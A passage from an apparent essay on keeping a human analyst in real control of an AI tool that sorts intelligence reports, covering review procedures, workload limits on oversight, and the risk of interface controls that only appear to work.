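The machine may now search those sources and any others, as long as it lists them. It arranges passages for and against each hypothesis, links each passage to the original and may add a hypothesis she missed. It can group reports that look like duplicates, but it keeps them all available. It must get her agreement before it drops a source, narrows the question or orders an inspection. It does not recommend a hypothesis, and it holds routine messages until she finishes the document she is reading.

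The analyst does the remaining checks herself. She reads every discarded report from the sources she named and a random sample of the other discarded reports. She opens the originals of the passages the conclusion most depends on, judges whether to believe them, and checks whether the machine has counted evidence she had already considered. Finally, she compares her conclusion with her first note and explains any change.

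Suppose the machine again mistakenly discards the informant's report as a duplicate. Because the analyst named the informant as a required source, the machine's summary has an empty row beside that name. Without that row, the summary would give no sign that a report was missing. If she overlooks the row, she can still catch the mistake when she reads the discarded reports.

The design cannot reveal a report from a source that neither the analyst nor the machine considered. Her first note might also commit her too strongly to the hypothesis of ordinary trade, in which case the evidence against it should appear at the top of the page.

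Staying in control also takes time. In an invented example, the full procedure takes 40 minutes and a quick review of the machine's work takes 10. In a seven-hour day, an analyst could give ten shipments the full procedure. If she had to handle 25, she could fully examine five and quickly review the other 20 in 400 of her 420 minutes. She should pick some of the five at random, since missing evidence can make a suspicious shipment look ordinary. If her managers then raised the number to 45, quick reviews alone would take 450 minutes, so she could not finish them in a day, even though she would still have full formal power to reopen cases.

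### Control that exists only on the screen

An interface can also make the analyst feel in control without giving her any control. Pagliari and colleagues call this illusory control and consider it common when people work with machines. For example, a slider labelled "weight given to informants" might change the order of reports on the screen but have no effect on the machine's assessment.

Some experiments suggest that such illusions are easy to create. People in the dot-steering game felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken commands. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' follow-up, when the machine displayed its confidence, binding was similar whether participants chose freely or had to accept the machine's choice. The display may have made up for the loss of choice, but binding in that experiment probably reflected attention or effort more than a feeling of control.

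In two online experiments, Le and colleagues (2026) led people to believe that a virtual agent might act in a shared task. Participants then rated their own control lower, but their binding grew stronger. A designer who measured only binding could conclude that a new screen had restored users' sense of agency when the users would report feeling less in control.

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that an illusion of control may keep operators involved and so counter the out-of-the-loop problem. They accept that this raises ethical questions, which designers must weigh against the benefit. The argument is most persuasive when the person has real power over a later step. For example, a slider that does nothing might keep an analyst reading the reports, and she could still refuse to sign the assessment.

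The objection to an illusion of control is that it could misplace responsibility. In the coercion experiment, people who followed orders felt much less responsible than those who chose freely, which at least reflected how little choice they had. A convincing illusion would remove this signal. If the crates turned out to hold machine tools, the records would show that the analyst had adjusted the slider and approved the result, and she might sincerely say she had been in charge. She could take the blame for an error caused by a filter she could not change, while the filter's designers escaped it.

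The illusion could also make the error more likely. An analyst who believes the slider makes the machine give due weight to informants' reports has less reason to look for a discarded one.

Real control can probably provide much of the same engagement. In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiment, most people accepted the model once they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles, and those small adjustments did change the result. If a little real influence is enough to keep people involved, designers have little reason to fake control. Where an analyst's changes would usually make the assessment worse, the organisation can tell her that she is only monitoring that step and make someone else answerable for it.

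An organisation can test whether its controls affect the analysis by rerunning old cases with different settings. If moving a slider from one end to the other never changes the assessment, even in cases that depend on an informant, the designers should either connect the slider to the analysis or remove it.
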